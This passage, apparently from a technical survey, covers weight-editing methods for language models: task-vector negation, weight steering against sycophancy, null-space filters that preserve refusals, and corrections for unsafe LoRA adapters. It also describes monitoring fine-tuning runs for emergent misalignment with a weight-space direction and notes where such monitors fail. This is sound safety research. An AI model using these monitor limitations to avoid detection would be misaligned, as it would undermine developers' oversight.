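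Their remedy is a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of the weight change to be perpendicular to one another, which tends to make different task vectors perpendicular too. On the largest CLIP model, with fine-tuning restricted to the attention blocks, the penalty lowered target accuracy after negation from 24.9% to 14.7% and ImageNet accuracy by one point. With linearised fine-tuning, the penalty made no difference to forgetting on that model. Such a penalty suits negation well because the developer trains the unwanted copy and can choose how to train it. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) proposes another penalty for linearised fine-tuning, which protects other tasks without needing their data.

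### When negation provably works

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the linear approximation and proves results for a very small nonlinear transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input is a sequence of tokens, which are unit vectors. Some tokens equal a pattern μ, some equal −μ, and the rest are irrelevant vectors perpendicular to μ. The correct label is +1 if μ outnumbers −μ, and −1 otherwise.

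A wanted task has the pattern μ₁ and an unwanted task has μ₂. Their correlation α = μ₁ᵀμ₂ is the cosine of the angle between the patterns. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if α = 0, aligned if α is positive, and contradictory if α is negative. Fine-tuning on each task separately gives τ₁ and τ₂, and the edited model is θ₀ + τ₁ − λτ₂. (Li and colleagues write the sign of λ the other way round.) The edit succeeds if the loss on the wanted task stays small and the loss on the unwanted task is at least some fixed constant. Provided that both fine-tuning runs used large enough batches and ran for long enough, the theorem guarantees success in these ranges:

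- Irrelevant tasks: any λ ≥ 0.
- Contradictory tasks: λ between a small multiple of |α| and a constant multiple of 1/α².
- Aligned tasks, with α below 1 by a margin c: λ between −c/2 and 0.

The guarantee therefore covers no subtraction in the aligned case. In every case, the wanted task's loss can also grow by up to β|λ|, where β is a small constant, so a very large λ can do harm even with irrelevant tasks.

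Setting λ = 0 counts as unlearning because the model before the edit, θ₀ + τ₁, has never trained on the unwanted task and has that skill only if it learned it from the wanted task. If a model had both skills in the form θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂, we would have to subtract (1 + λ)τ₂ to reach the same endpoint, θ₀ + τ₁ − λτ₂. An assistant that learned everything in one run may not have weights that split into such a sum.

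The proof uses the fact that, after fine-tuning, this small model's attention concentrates on the tokens that carry the task's pattern, and a fixed share of the MLP's rows point almost exactly along μ or −μ. In a linear simplification, the edited classifier is μ₁ − λμ₂, which gives the wanted pattern a score of 1 − λα and the unwanted one a score of α − λ. Setting λ = α reduces the unwanted score to zero and makes the wanted score 1 − α², which is 0.99 when α = 0.1 but only 0.19 when α = 0.9. When α is negative, subtraction raises the wanted score.

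Li and colleagues tested the pattern on Colored-MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits, with a small image transformer that had to tell odd digits from even ones. In the wanted task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In the unwanted task, the colours were random (irrelevant), nearly the same as in the wanted task (aligned) or reversed (contradictory). They tried 16 values of λ and kept the one with the largest gap between accuracy on the two tasks.

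| Relation between tasks | Measured correlation | Best λ | Wanted task (%) | Unwanted task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | 1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

With irrelevant tasks, negation works as intended and reduces the unwanted skill to the level of guessing. With aligned tasks, making no edit works best, and accuracy on the unwanted task stays at 90.5% because learning the wanted task also teaches the unwanted one. With contradictory tasks, the edited model is wrong 95% of the time on a two-way question, so it still distinguishes the two answers, and reversing its output would make it right 95% of the time. This case looks like the greatest success because defining unlearning as a high loss doesn't separate it from real forgetting.

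A test on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, is closer to the developer's situation. The researchers fine-tuned it on two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book alone. At full strength, the subtraction reduced the overlap between the model's text and that book by 37%. It also reduced overlap with the second Harry Potter book by 35% and with *Pride and Prejudice*, which was less correlated with the target, by 15%. When the researchers used LoRA adapters instead of full fine-tuning, the drops were 36%, 24% and 14%.

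The guarantee is therefore weakest where the unwanted behaviour resembles a wanted one. For example, agreeing with a user who is wrong may resemble agreeing with a user who is right, at least in the early layers, where Vennemeyer and colleagues found almost the same direction for both.

### A bound on the harm to other tasks

Zeng and colleagues prove a result that applies to models of any size. Let ℓⱼ be the loss on a control task j, and subtract the task vector of another task i from the starting model. Then

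ℓⱼ(θ₀ − λτᵢ) − ℓⱼ(θ₀) ≤ KⱼC(3/2 + ε).

Here C is an upper limit on the squared length of every task vector, ε is the largest dot product between two different task vectors, scaled by their size, and Kⱼ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. The proof assumes that each fine-tuned model is at a flat point of its own loss, that the limit on curvature holds as far as the edited model, and that λ is between 0 and 1.

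The edited model differs from the one fine-tuned on task j by τⱼ + λτᵢ, whose squared length is at most 2C(1 + ε). Starting from a flat point, the loss can rise by at most Kⱼ/2 times the squared distance, so here it rises by at most KⱼC(1 + ε). The difference in loss between the fine-tuned model and the starting one adds at most another KⱼC/2.

This guarantee is weak. It limits how much the edit can harm control tasks but doesn't show that the model has forgotten the target. Even if all task vectors are perpendicular, so that ε is zero, the bound is still 1.5KⱼC. It also doesn't shrink with λ, although an edit of strength zero does no harm. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on task j can lower its loss by at most KⱼC/2, so the bound allows the edit to raise that loss by three times that amount. The bound is more useful for identifying what limits the damage, namely short task vectors, flat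 minima and little overlap.

### How selective negation is in practice

The most thorough test of selectivity comes from robotics. Wang and colleagues took a model that controls a simulated robot arm and subtracted the task vector for each of its ten skills in turn, such as opening a drawer. They measured all ten skills after every edit. At λ = 1, five edits suppressed the target skill while the other nine skills kept an average of 58% of their original success rate. Three edits failed to suppress their target, and the remaining two suppressed it but also destroyed the other nine skills.

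The researchers then tuned λ for the five workable skills and tested them from new starting positions. Each target skill failed in all 20 trials. Testing the targets alone would have missed the damage to the other skills, which kept only 52% of their success rate on average, ranging from 78% after one edit to 4% after another.

Subtracting a random vector of the same size cut the target's success by only about a quarter, so the direction of the edit matters. But the angles between task vectors didn't explain the damage to other skills. Across four groups of tasks, the average cosine was always about 0.01, while the average success rate of the non-target skills ranged from 6% to 62%. That counts against using perpendicular task vectors as evidence of disentanglement. The first-order condition requires a task vector to be perpendicular to the gradients on another task's inputs, and two task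 vectors can be perpendicular to each other without meeting it. The full ten-skill results come from one training run in simulation, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

Negation can also leave a behaviour largely intact. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) fine-tuned two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 15 roles and tried to remove two of them by negation. The models still performed about as well in those two roles as they had before the edit. The paper attributes this to the roles sharing a low-rank space of weight changes.

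Another difficulty is that τ depends on how the developer trains the unwanted copy. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found that accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten varied by up to 15 percentage points with settings such as the learning rate. This is proxy error from noise, because the same examples can give different task vectors. Kim and colleagues fine-tune 10 to 30 copies with different settings, keep only the 5–10% of weights that change in the same direction in every copy, and subtract the average change. They reason that the data should push a weight the same way every time, while the effects of the settings should vary.

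### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

Averaging over settings can't remove a side effect that every copy picks up. If all the sycophantic examples are short and chatty, every copy learns to be short and chatty, and negation subtracts that too. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger address this with contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune one copy to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, and use the difference:

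w = θ₊ − θ₋.

A model produces the training data by answering simple questions under a system prompt (a standing instruction) that asks for the trait or for its opposite. The system prompt is left out during fine-tuning, so each copy has to absorb the trait or its opposite into its weights. If the two weight changes are s + b and s − b, where s is what they share and b is the behaviour, subtracting the second from the first leaves 2b. This is the weight-space counterpart of a difference of means, and it carries the same risk of mixing the behaviour with other things that differ between the two copies.

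The researchers subtracted w to reduce sycophancy and compared this with activation steering at run time. They used test questions that were further from the training data than those in earlier evaluations, and activation steering was surprisingly weak on them. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing what the model said and not just its tone. It also had a stronger effect before general abilities began to suffer.

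In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer. This made the model sycophantic as a side effect, which they measured by testing it with users who were always wrong. Weight steering removed part of the sycophancy while keeping the model's gains on the task. In a similar test, training on ordinary maths problems had made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Weight steering brought refusals back up, but activation steering built from the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalised surprisingly well.

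A developer can also use w to monitor training. Fierro and Roger computed an "evil" direction in weight space and measured its cosine similarity with the weight changes from other fine-tuning runs. With a few exceptions, the similarity separated runs on data that causes emergent misalignment from control runs. The check doesn't require a prompt on which the model misbehaves, which is an advantage because ordinary test questions can easily miss this kind of misalignment. Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary and point out that a developer can do little with a single number that may be unreliable.

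The two researchers acknowledge other limits. The tasks were simple, and they compared weight steering with only one method of activation steering. The direction may miss kinds of misbehaviour that are too subtle for people to recognise and write examples of. Monitoring would also fail if misalignment arose from a model's reasoning at run time rather than from a disposition stored in its weights. The researchers checked side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. This limit matters most for anyone who wants to use the method now, because Si and colleagues found cases where steering ruined open-ended answers but left multiple-choice scores intact.

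### Extracting the unwanted part of a joint update

Both methods so far need extra fine-tuning runs to build the vector they subtract. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, instead look for an unwanted component τ_F inside τ, the weight change the model has already undergone, without assuming that τ is the sum of a good part and a bad part. Removing τ_F should leave a weight change that has little effect on the examples to forget, and should barely affect the examples to retain.

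The search uses a fact about gradient descent. Each step changes a linear layer by a matrix built from that layer's inputs, so the total change lies approximately in the span of the inputs seen in training. Tang and colleagues run both sets of examples through the model and find a few main directions of each layer's inputs, Q_F for the examples to forget and Q_R for those to retain. For each layer they choose τ_F to make

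‖(τ − τ_F)Q_F‖² + ρ‖τ_F Q_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

small. The first term is what remains of the weight change on forget directions, the second is the disturbance to retained directions, and the third keeps the correction small. The exact minimiser has a simple form. It removes the weight change along each forget direction in the proportion 1/(1 + γ + ρσ²), where σ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the retained subspace. With γ = 0 and ρ = 9, say, it removes all of the change along a direction that only the forget examples use, and a tenth of it along a direction that both sets share fully.

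The paper proves two bounds for each layer, both averaged over the example sets. The first limits the size of the output that the remaining weight change still produces on forget inputs, and the second limits the size of the disturbance that the edit causes on retained inputs. Neither bound extends to the model's final answers. In the experiments, the λ that worked best was larger than the value that minimizes the main term of the first bound, so the bounds motivate the method but don't fully explain it.

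The main tests removed groups of five related classes, such as trees, from an image classifier with 100 classes. The table gives averages over three groups for a classifier that started from pre-trained weights. Ideally, the edited classifier would match a model retrained without the removed classes.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten classes (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0 | 80.5 |
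| Plain negation | 2.3 | 72.8 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 73.5 |
| Unmerge | 0.1 | 79.3 |

Tang and colleagues think the gap arises because a vector from fine-tuning on the forget examples also contains directions that the retained classes use. They measured this overlap in each layer, on a scale where 1 means that the average forget direction lies entirely inside the retained subspace. It was 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block. Leaving the first 35 to 40 layers unedited improved accuracy on retained classes and test images by two to five points.

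The evidence for language models is limited. In a preliminary test, the researchers removed facts about fictional authors from Llama-3.2-3B. The edited model scored 0.630 for general usefulness, against 0.650 for a model that had never seen the facts. The method also removed the facts slightly better than the strongest rival method they tested.

The method removes what the forget examples have in common, so it can't delete arbitrary records. When the researchers used it to make the model forget half of the images in each tree class, accuracy fell just as much on the other half. With a random selection of images, it did almost nothing. A score that compares the two subspaces before the edit was low for the random selection, which gives a developer some warning that the method won't work. Sycophancy is a more suitable target because it is a shared behaviour and not a list of conversations,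 but the sycophantic examples would still need directions that the useful ones don't share.

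## Filtering an update so that chosen outputs stay fixed

Tang and colleagues penalise changes in how the model handles the examples a developer wants to retain, but their method still allows some change if it helps the model to forget. A stricter method removes every part of a proposed update that would affect the model's response to chosen prompts. The update can come from a formula that corrects a fact, a fine-tuning run, or an adapter that someone else trained.

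### The filter and its proof

Suppose a developer wants to update a matrix W without changing what it does on some protected prompts, such as harmful requests that the model now refuses. The developer runs those prompts through the model, records every input vector that W receives, and stacks the vectors as the columns of a matrix K. An update Δ changes the outputs on these inputs by ΔK, so the developer needs ΔK = 0. Let P = I − VVᵀ be the projection that deletes the subspace spanned by the recorded inputs. Then PK = 0, and applying ΔP instead of Δ gives

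(W + ΔP)K = WK + Δ(PK) = WK.

The earlier edits used the same kind of projection, but on the other side of the matrix. PW removes part of the matrix's output, while ΔP removes part of the input to the update.

K can have 100,000 columns, so editors usually compute P from KKᵀ, which is only as wide as the layer's input. This gives the same P because xᵀK = 0 exactly when xᵀKKᵀ = 0. The first equation implies the second by multiplying by Kᵀ, and the second implies the first because |Kᵀx|² = xᵀKKᵀx = 0. The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are perpendicular directions uᵢ, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the sum of the squared components of the protected inputs along uᵢ. If λᵢ is zero, no protected input has a component along uᵢ, and P keeps only these directions.

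The guarantee also covers every weighted sum of protected inputs, because ΔP maps all of these to zero. On any other input h, the output changes by ΔPh, which is small if h lies close to the span of the protected inputs and can be large otherwise.

### The error from an approximate null space

In practice, 100,000 noisy inputs tend to use every direction at least a little. No eigenvalue is then exactly zero, and an exact filter would delete the whole update. Editors therefore keep directions with small eigenvalues too, up to some threshold t. Writing ‖·‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and summing over the directions kept,

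‖ΔPK‖² = Σ λᵢ|Δuᵢ|² ≤ t Σ |Δuᵢ|² = t‖ΔP‖² ≤ t‖Δ‖².

The total squared change in the protected outputs is thus at most t times the squared size of the update.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the protected inputs are (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). KKᵀ has an eigenvalue of 200 along the first axis and 0.02 along the second. An exact filter would remove the whole update, but with t = 0.02 the developer keeps the second axis, and a proposed update of (4, 3) becomes (0, 3). The protected outputs change by 0.3 and −0.3, and the squares of these changes add to 0.18, which is 0.02 × 3². But on an unprotected input of (0, 5), the output changes by 15.

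A larger t allows a wider range of updates but weakens the protection. If the editor divides KKᵀ by the number of columns in K before applying t, then t limits the average squared change in the protected outputs instead of the total, and a few of them could change much more than the rest.

### Correcting thousands of facts

The filter became well known through factual editing. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, treat an MLP's output matrix as a memory. For a prompt such as "The latest Olympic Games were held in", the matrix's input acts as a key and its output as the stored value that leads the model to "Paris". To change the fact, the editor first searches for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, then solves for a weight change that produces it. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, Y₁ the desired outputs and K_p the keys of facts corrected earlier,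 AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − Y₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖².

The projector P, which uses a threshold of 0.01, protects the keys of 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. Earlier corrections get weaker protection, because the last term only penalises changes to them.

Suppose there is one new fact and no earlier ones. Let k be the new key and r the change wanted in the output. The update is r(Pk)ᵀ/(1 + |Pk|²), which produces a fraction |Pk|²/(1 + |Pk|²) of the wanted change. That fraction is 90% if |Pk|² = 9 and 20% if |Pk|² = 0.25. If the new key lies within the span of the protected keys, Pk is zero and the filter blocks the entire change.

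Fang and colleagues replaced 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B, 100 at a time, with deliberately false ones. MEMIT, an earlier method, uses a single objective that balances preserving old facts against storing new ones. The table's last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still assigns the correct fact a higher probability than the false one.

| Model | New fact preferred (%) | Preferred when reworded (%) | Similar facts still correct (%) |
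|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is much better than MEMIT on every measure, but the model's accuracy on similar facts fell by 22 points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the protected keys came from a random sample of other facts, the null space was approximate, and the edit changed five layers.

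Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same figures for this model and then edited up to 10,000 facts. General ability stayed stable up to about 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had found, but later declined in some models. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from roughly 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, so filling K with encyclopedia facts does not guarantee that a model's refusals will stay the same.

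Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may fill up. Another possible reason is that the error bound applies to the sum of all the updates. For updates of equal size, the bound grows in proportion to their number if they are perpendicular to one another, and with the square of their number if they all point the same way.

The evidence for a breakdown near 5,000 edits is hard to interpret, though. At that point all four models tested preferred the new fact 48–49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, but GPT-J recovered to 97.8% after 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, and couldn't tell whether the edits or the published code caused this.

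The method also did badly on Gemma-2-2B, where the edited model preferred the new fact only 45% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan blame the normalisation that Gemma 2 applies to an MLP's output, which they think invalidates the assumptions behind the projection. That could explain why edits failed, since the edit is calculated as if the output were added to the residual stream unscaled. But it doesn't affect the preservation result, because normalising an unchanged output gives an unchanged vector.

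### When a layer's inputs shift

The proof fixes a matrix's outputs for given inputs. If earlier layers change, a protected prompt no longer produces the same inputs. Suppose an input moves from h to h + δ. The output then changes by

Wδ + ΔPh + ΔPδ,

and the filter removes only the middle term.

δ stays at zero in one case, when the developer filters every changed matrix exactly, using the inputs at every token of the protected prompts and their answers. The first changed layer then gives its old outputs, so the next layer receives its old inputs, and so on through the remaining layers. The model therefore gives the same answers to those prompts as before. This reasoning fails if the developer leaves some changed matrices unfiltered or sets the threshold above zero.

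The problem matters most in fine-tuning, which can change every layer. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds K from harmful prompts that the original model refuses, and multiplies the gradient by the resulting projector at each training step. It filters only the gradients of the MLPs' output matrices, so attention and the rest of each MLP can still change the inputs to those matrices. The paper's algorithm filters the gradient, but the experiments use AdamW, which then rescales each weight's gradient separately. This can move the update out of the null space unless the developer filters the update AdamW produces.

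Peng and colleagues limit the shift in inputs by penalizing changes in activations during fine-tuning. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, and pick out 100 features linked to refusal. The penalty grows as the values of those features on harmful prompts move away from their original values.

The table gives the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over three fine-tuning tasks.

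| Fine-tuning method | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.7 | 64.8 |
| Weight filter only | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Activation penalty only | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| Both | 10.1 | 23.8 |

On Gemma, the two constraints together worked better than either alone, as expected from the argument about shifting inputs. On Mistral, the weight filter did better without the penalty, so the paper's conclusion that coupling is necessary is too strong. The constraints did not stop harm completely, even together. Peng and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by mixing harmful examples into the training data. When 5% of the data was harmful, the harmful rate was 72.7% without protection and 10.5% with both constraints. When half was harmful, the rates were 82.0% and 30.8%.

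### Correcting an adapter after training

A developer who has downloaded a finished LoRA adapter can't filter its training steps. The developer could collect harmful prompts and use them to apply a null-space filter to the adapter, but several methods work without prompts. They subtract the weights of a pre-trained model from those of its safety-trained chat version, giving D = W_chat − W_base for each matrix, and assume that the main directions of D are the ones responsible for safe behaviour.

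*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version. It projects an adapter's update onto the columns of D and uses the projected update in place of the original if the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold. The paper defines the projector as D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ. For a square D of full rank, this formula gives the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged, so a useful filter has to favour D's main directions. The paper's faster alternative, DDᵀ/‖D‖, does this by giving more weight to directions in which D is large, although it is not strictly a projection.

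They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then applied the correction. On a harmfulness scale from 1 (safest) to 5, the corrected model scored 1.06 with the faster formula and 1.18 with the exact one. Its general quality scores were 6.3 and 6.0 out of 10.

Safe LoRA confines the update to output directions that safety training used. Unlike the null-space filter, it doesn't fix the output on any prompt. If D is the change that safety training made to the weights, an update of −D would return the model to its weights before safety training. The exact projection would leave that update unchanged, because a subspace that contains a vector also contains its negative.

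A method from May 2026 softens the projection. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, find the main input directions and the main output directions of D, keeping enough of each to account for 95% of D's squared size. They then split the adapter's update into four blocks, according to whether its input side and its output side lie within these directions. The block that lies within both stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the other blocks by 1/(1 + λ), where

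λ = E / (E_in + 0.05 E_total).

Here E is the block's squared size, E_in that of the untouched block, and E_total that of the whole update. If the untouched block has squared size 4 and the other blocks have 1, 1 and 4, their multipliers are about 0.82, 0.82 and 0.53. If the whole update lies in one of the other blocks, λ reaches its maximum of 20 and about 5% of the update remains. These multipliers exactly minimise the change to the update plus a penalty on each of the other blocks. A last step approximates the result with an adapter of the original rank.

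Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the correction on adapters trained on 20,000 examples of following detailed instructions, 5% of which they had replaced with unsafe answers. In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, and "utility" is its score on an instruction-following test. RESTA is an alternative method that adds a safety vector to the weights.

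| Model | Llama-3.2-3B harmful | Llama-3.2-3B utility | Gemma-3-4B harmful | Gemma-3-4B utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Uncorrected LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| RESTA | 5.2 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 63.6 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA brought harmful compliance below its original level on both models and kept most or all of the gain in utility. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama, where its threshold was the default from its published code. The harmful compliance rates come from a search for common refusal phrases, which doesn't measure whether an answer that isn't a refusal is harmful.

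The paper describes the subspace as "only a proxy" that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other things the model learned in chat training, and it claims no formal guarantee of safe behaviour. It also cites work that casts doubt on whether safety has a separate subspace.

### Learning the correction from examples

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) instead use weight translation, which trains neural networks to turn the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of a safe one. For each of about 80 datasets in eight fields, such as law and chemistry, they trained one adapter on the dataset alone and another on the dataset plus safety examples. They trained the networks on most of these pairs and tested them on the rest. Building a translator takes safety data and many training runs, and each base model needs its own translator. A user can then correct a new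 adapter without any data.

A cautious kind of network kept the adapter's expertise but left more harmful behaviour. An aggressive kind was usually safer but made adapters from every field nearly identical. Their average cosine similarity between fields was 0.91, compared with 0.09 for adapters that had been through safety training. The final system, NeWTral, mixes the outputs of both kinds for each matrix, in proportions that another network predicts from statistics of the weights. Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion weights, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from about 70% to 13%. Answers to harmless questions were still about 88% similar to the uncorrected adapter's.

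Arazzi and colleagues also applied the earlier corrections, including SPLoRA, to their own adapters. SPLoRA removes the adapter layers that differ most from a safe reference. The starting rates differ because SPLoRA and CSULoRA need a chat model as their base.

| Method | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | Knowledge kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 71.4 | 53.7 | 65.6 |
| SPLoRA | 54.1 | 46.8 | 73.2 |
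| CSULoRA | 54.1 | 43.6 | 68.0 |
| NeWTral | 71.4 | 10.5 | 87.4 |

CSULoRA does far worse here than in its own paper, so a good score on one kind of adapter is weak evidence that a method will work on another. Arazzi and colleagues think that a single safety subspace can't suit every adapter. In Qwen2.5-7B, they compared the weight changes that separate unsafe adapters from their safe counterparts, and found an average cosine of only 0.028 between fields. Part of that low figure may be noise, because each pair came from two separate training runs, and random differences between runs would also lower the cosine. Comparing repeated runs within one field would show how much.

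Weight translation has no counterpart to (W + ΔP)K = WK, so the evidence for it is purely experimental. The results are weaker on 14 adapters that the researchers downloaded from a public site. Harmful answers from these adapters fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, but two of the adapters got worse. Over 1,000 prompts, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful.

The correction can also lose most of its effect even when most of it remains in the weights. In the researchers' own stress test, a model gave harmful answers to 2.5% of harmful questions after the normal correction, and to 85.0% when less than half of the correction was cancelled.

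## When the estimated direction is noisy, biased or ambiguous

When a developer projects out the wrong direction, the damage depends on the angle between that direction and the right one. If the direction was estimated as a difference of means, we can roughly predict the angle.

### What an error in the angle costs

Suppose the true direction u and the estimate û are unit vectors separated by an angle θ. Projecting û out of u leaves u − û cos θ, whose squared length is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ. The edit therefore leaves a component of u with length sin θ.

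The edit also removes part of a direction it should leave alone. We can write û = u cos θ + e sin θ, where e is a unit vector perpendicular to u. In the worst case, e is itself a useful direction. Its component along û is sin θ, so the projection subtracts û sin θ from it, which removes a fraction sin²θ of the useful component. A useful direction perpendicular to both u and e loses nothing.

| Angle θ | Cosine similarity | Length of the true direction left | Largest loss of a useful component |
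|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 75% |

Even at a cosine of 0.87 between the estimated and true directions, half the length of the true direction survives, and a useful direction can lose a quarter of its signal. The surviving piece has a component of only sin²θ along u, and the rest points along e. At θ = 10°, a later layer that reads exactly along u recovers 3% of the original signal, while a layer that can use the whole surviving piece recovers 17%.

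### How many examples a direction needs

Suppose the activations in each class scatter around the class mean with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates, and the true means differ by δu. The average of n examples has a variance of σ²/n per coordinate, and the difference between two such averages has 2σ²/n. Over all d coordinates, the noise in the estimate has an expected squared length of 2σ²d/n. When d is large, nearly all of this noise is perpendicular to u, so the estimate's squared length is about δ² + 2σ²d/n, of which δ² lies along u. Hence

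cos²θ ≈ δ² / (δ² + 2σ²d/n).

If activations have d = 4096 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ = 1 in each, and the class means are δ = 2 apart, a classifier that knew the true direction u would sort 84% of examples correctly. With n = 100 examples per class, cos²θ is 4/85.92, or 0.047, so the angle θ between the estimated and true directions is about 77° and the projection would leave almost all of the difference between the classes in place. The angle falls to 55° with 1,000 examples per class and 18° with 20,000. Reaching 10° would take about 66,000 per class.

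These figures are pessimistic because they assume equal noise in every direction, while the error depends on the total noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when one class average is fixed and the other comes from N random examples, the variance of their difference, summed over all coordinates, is tr(Σ)/N, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the random examples and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of their variances. When both classes are random, (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)/n replaces 2σ²d/n in the formula. If only 100 of the 4,096 directions had σ = 1 and the rest had no noise, 100 examples per class would give an angle of 35° instead of 77°. Pairing the examples also helps, because whatever the two in a pair share cancels when we subtract one from the other.

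In practice, directions settle faster than the equal-noise formula predicts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using pairs of prompts that ended in opposite answers. He compared vectors from small random subsets with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These cosines somewhat overstate the similarity to the true direction, because each subset is part of the reference set and shares some of its noise. After correction with the same noise model, a measured cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the true direction, or 29°.

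Mislabelled examples also raise the number needed. If a random fraction p of the labels is wrong, the expected difference of means keeps its direction but shrinks to (1 − 2p)δ. Mislabelling a quarter of the examples halves this difference, so the developer needs roughly four times as many examples to keep the same angle between the estimated and true directions. If half the labels are wrong, the expected difference is zero and the estimate is only noise.

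### The Davis–Kahan bound for subspaces

A developer who wants to delete several directions usually takes the leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from data. The Davis–Kahan theorem (1970) bounds how far sampling error can rotate the subspace these eigenvectors span.

Two subspaces of dimension k have k principal angles between them. If V and V̂ have orthonormal columns that span the true and estimated subspaces respectively, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of V̂ᵀV. The largest angle corresponds to θ above, because its sine is the maximum length that a unit vector in the true subspace can have after the edit.

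Let M be the symmetric matrix that unlimited data would give, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let M̂ be the matrix from the sample. The original theorem involves a gap between eigenvalues of M and eigenvalues of M̂. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the eigenvalues of M. For the k leading eigenvectors, it implies

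‖sin Θ‖ ≤ 2√k ‖M̂ − M‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles. On the right, ‖M̂ − M‖ is the greatest length to which the error matrix can stretch a unit vector. The bound on the subspace error is proportional to the matrix error divided by the gap between the last eigenvalue the developer keeps and the first one they drop.

Suppose M has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and sampling error rotates its eigenvectors by an angle whose sine is 0.1. The matrix error is then 0.2, and the bound for the leading eigenvector is 2 × 0.2/2 = 0.2, twice the true sine. If the eigenvalues were 3 and 2.8, the same matrix error would give a bound of 2 × 0.2/0.2 = 2, which is useless because no sine exceeds 1. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small matrix error can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle.

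Yu and colleagues also prove a version for the singular vectors of rectangular matrices, such as a table with one row per pair of examples. Both versions bound how far the direction estimated from the sample can be from the one unlimited data would give. If unlimited data would still put the wrong direction first, the edit can be wrong even if the bound is tiny.

### ProFS: separating toxicity from noise

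*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, Dey and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProFS, the toxicity edit mentioned earlier, which is designed to cope with noisy examples. ProFS uses N pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and processes each chosen layer in three steps.

1. Centring. Record one activation vector per sentence, and put the difference for each pair in a row of a matrix T₀. Average the non-toxic vectors to get μ, and project μ out of every row: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/|μ|²).
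2. Singular value decomposition. Take the k leading right singular vectors of T as the columns of V. These are the directions in which the pairs differ most.
3. Projection. Replace the MLP's output matrix W with (I − VVᵀ)W.

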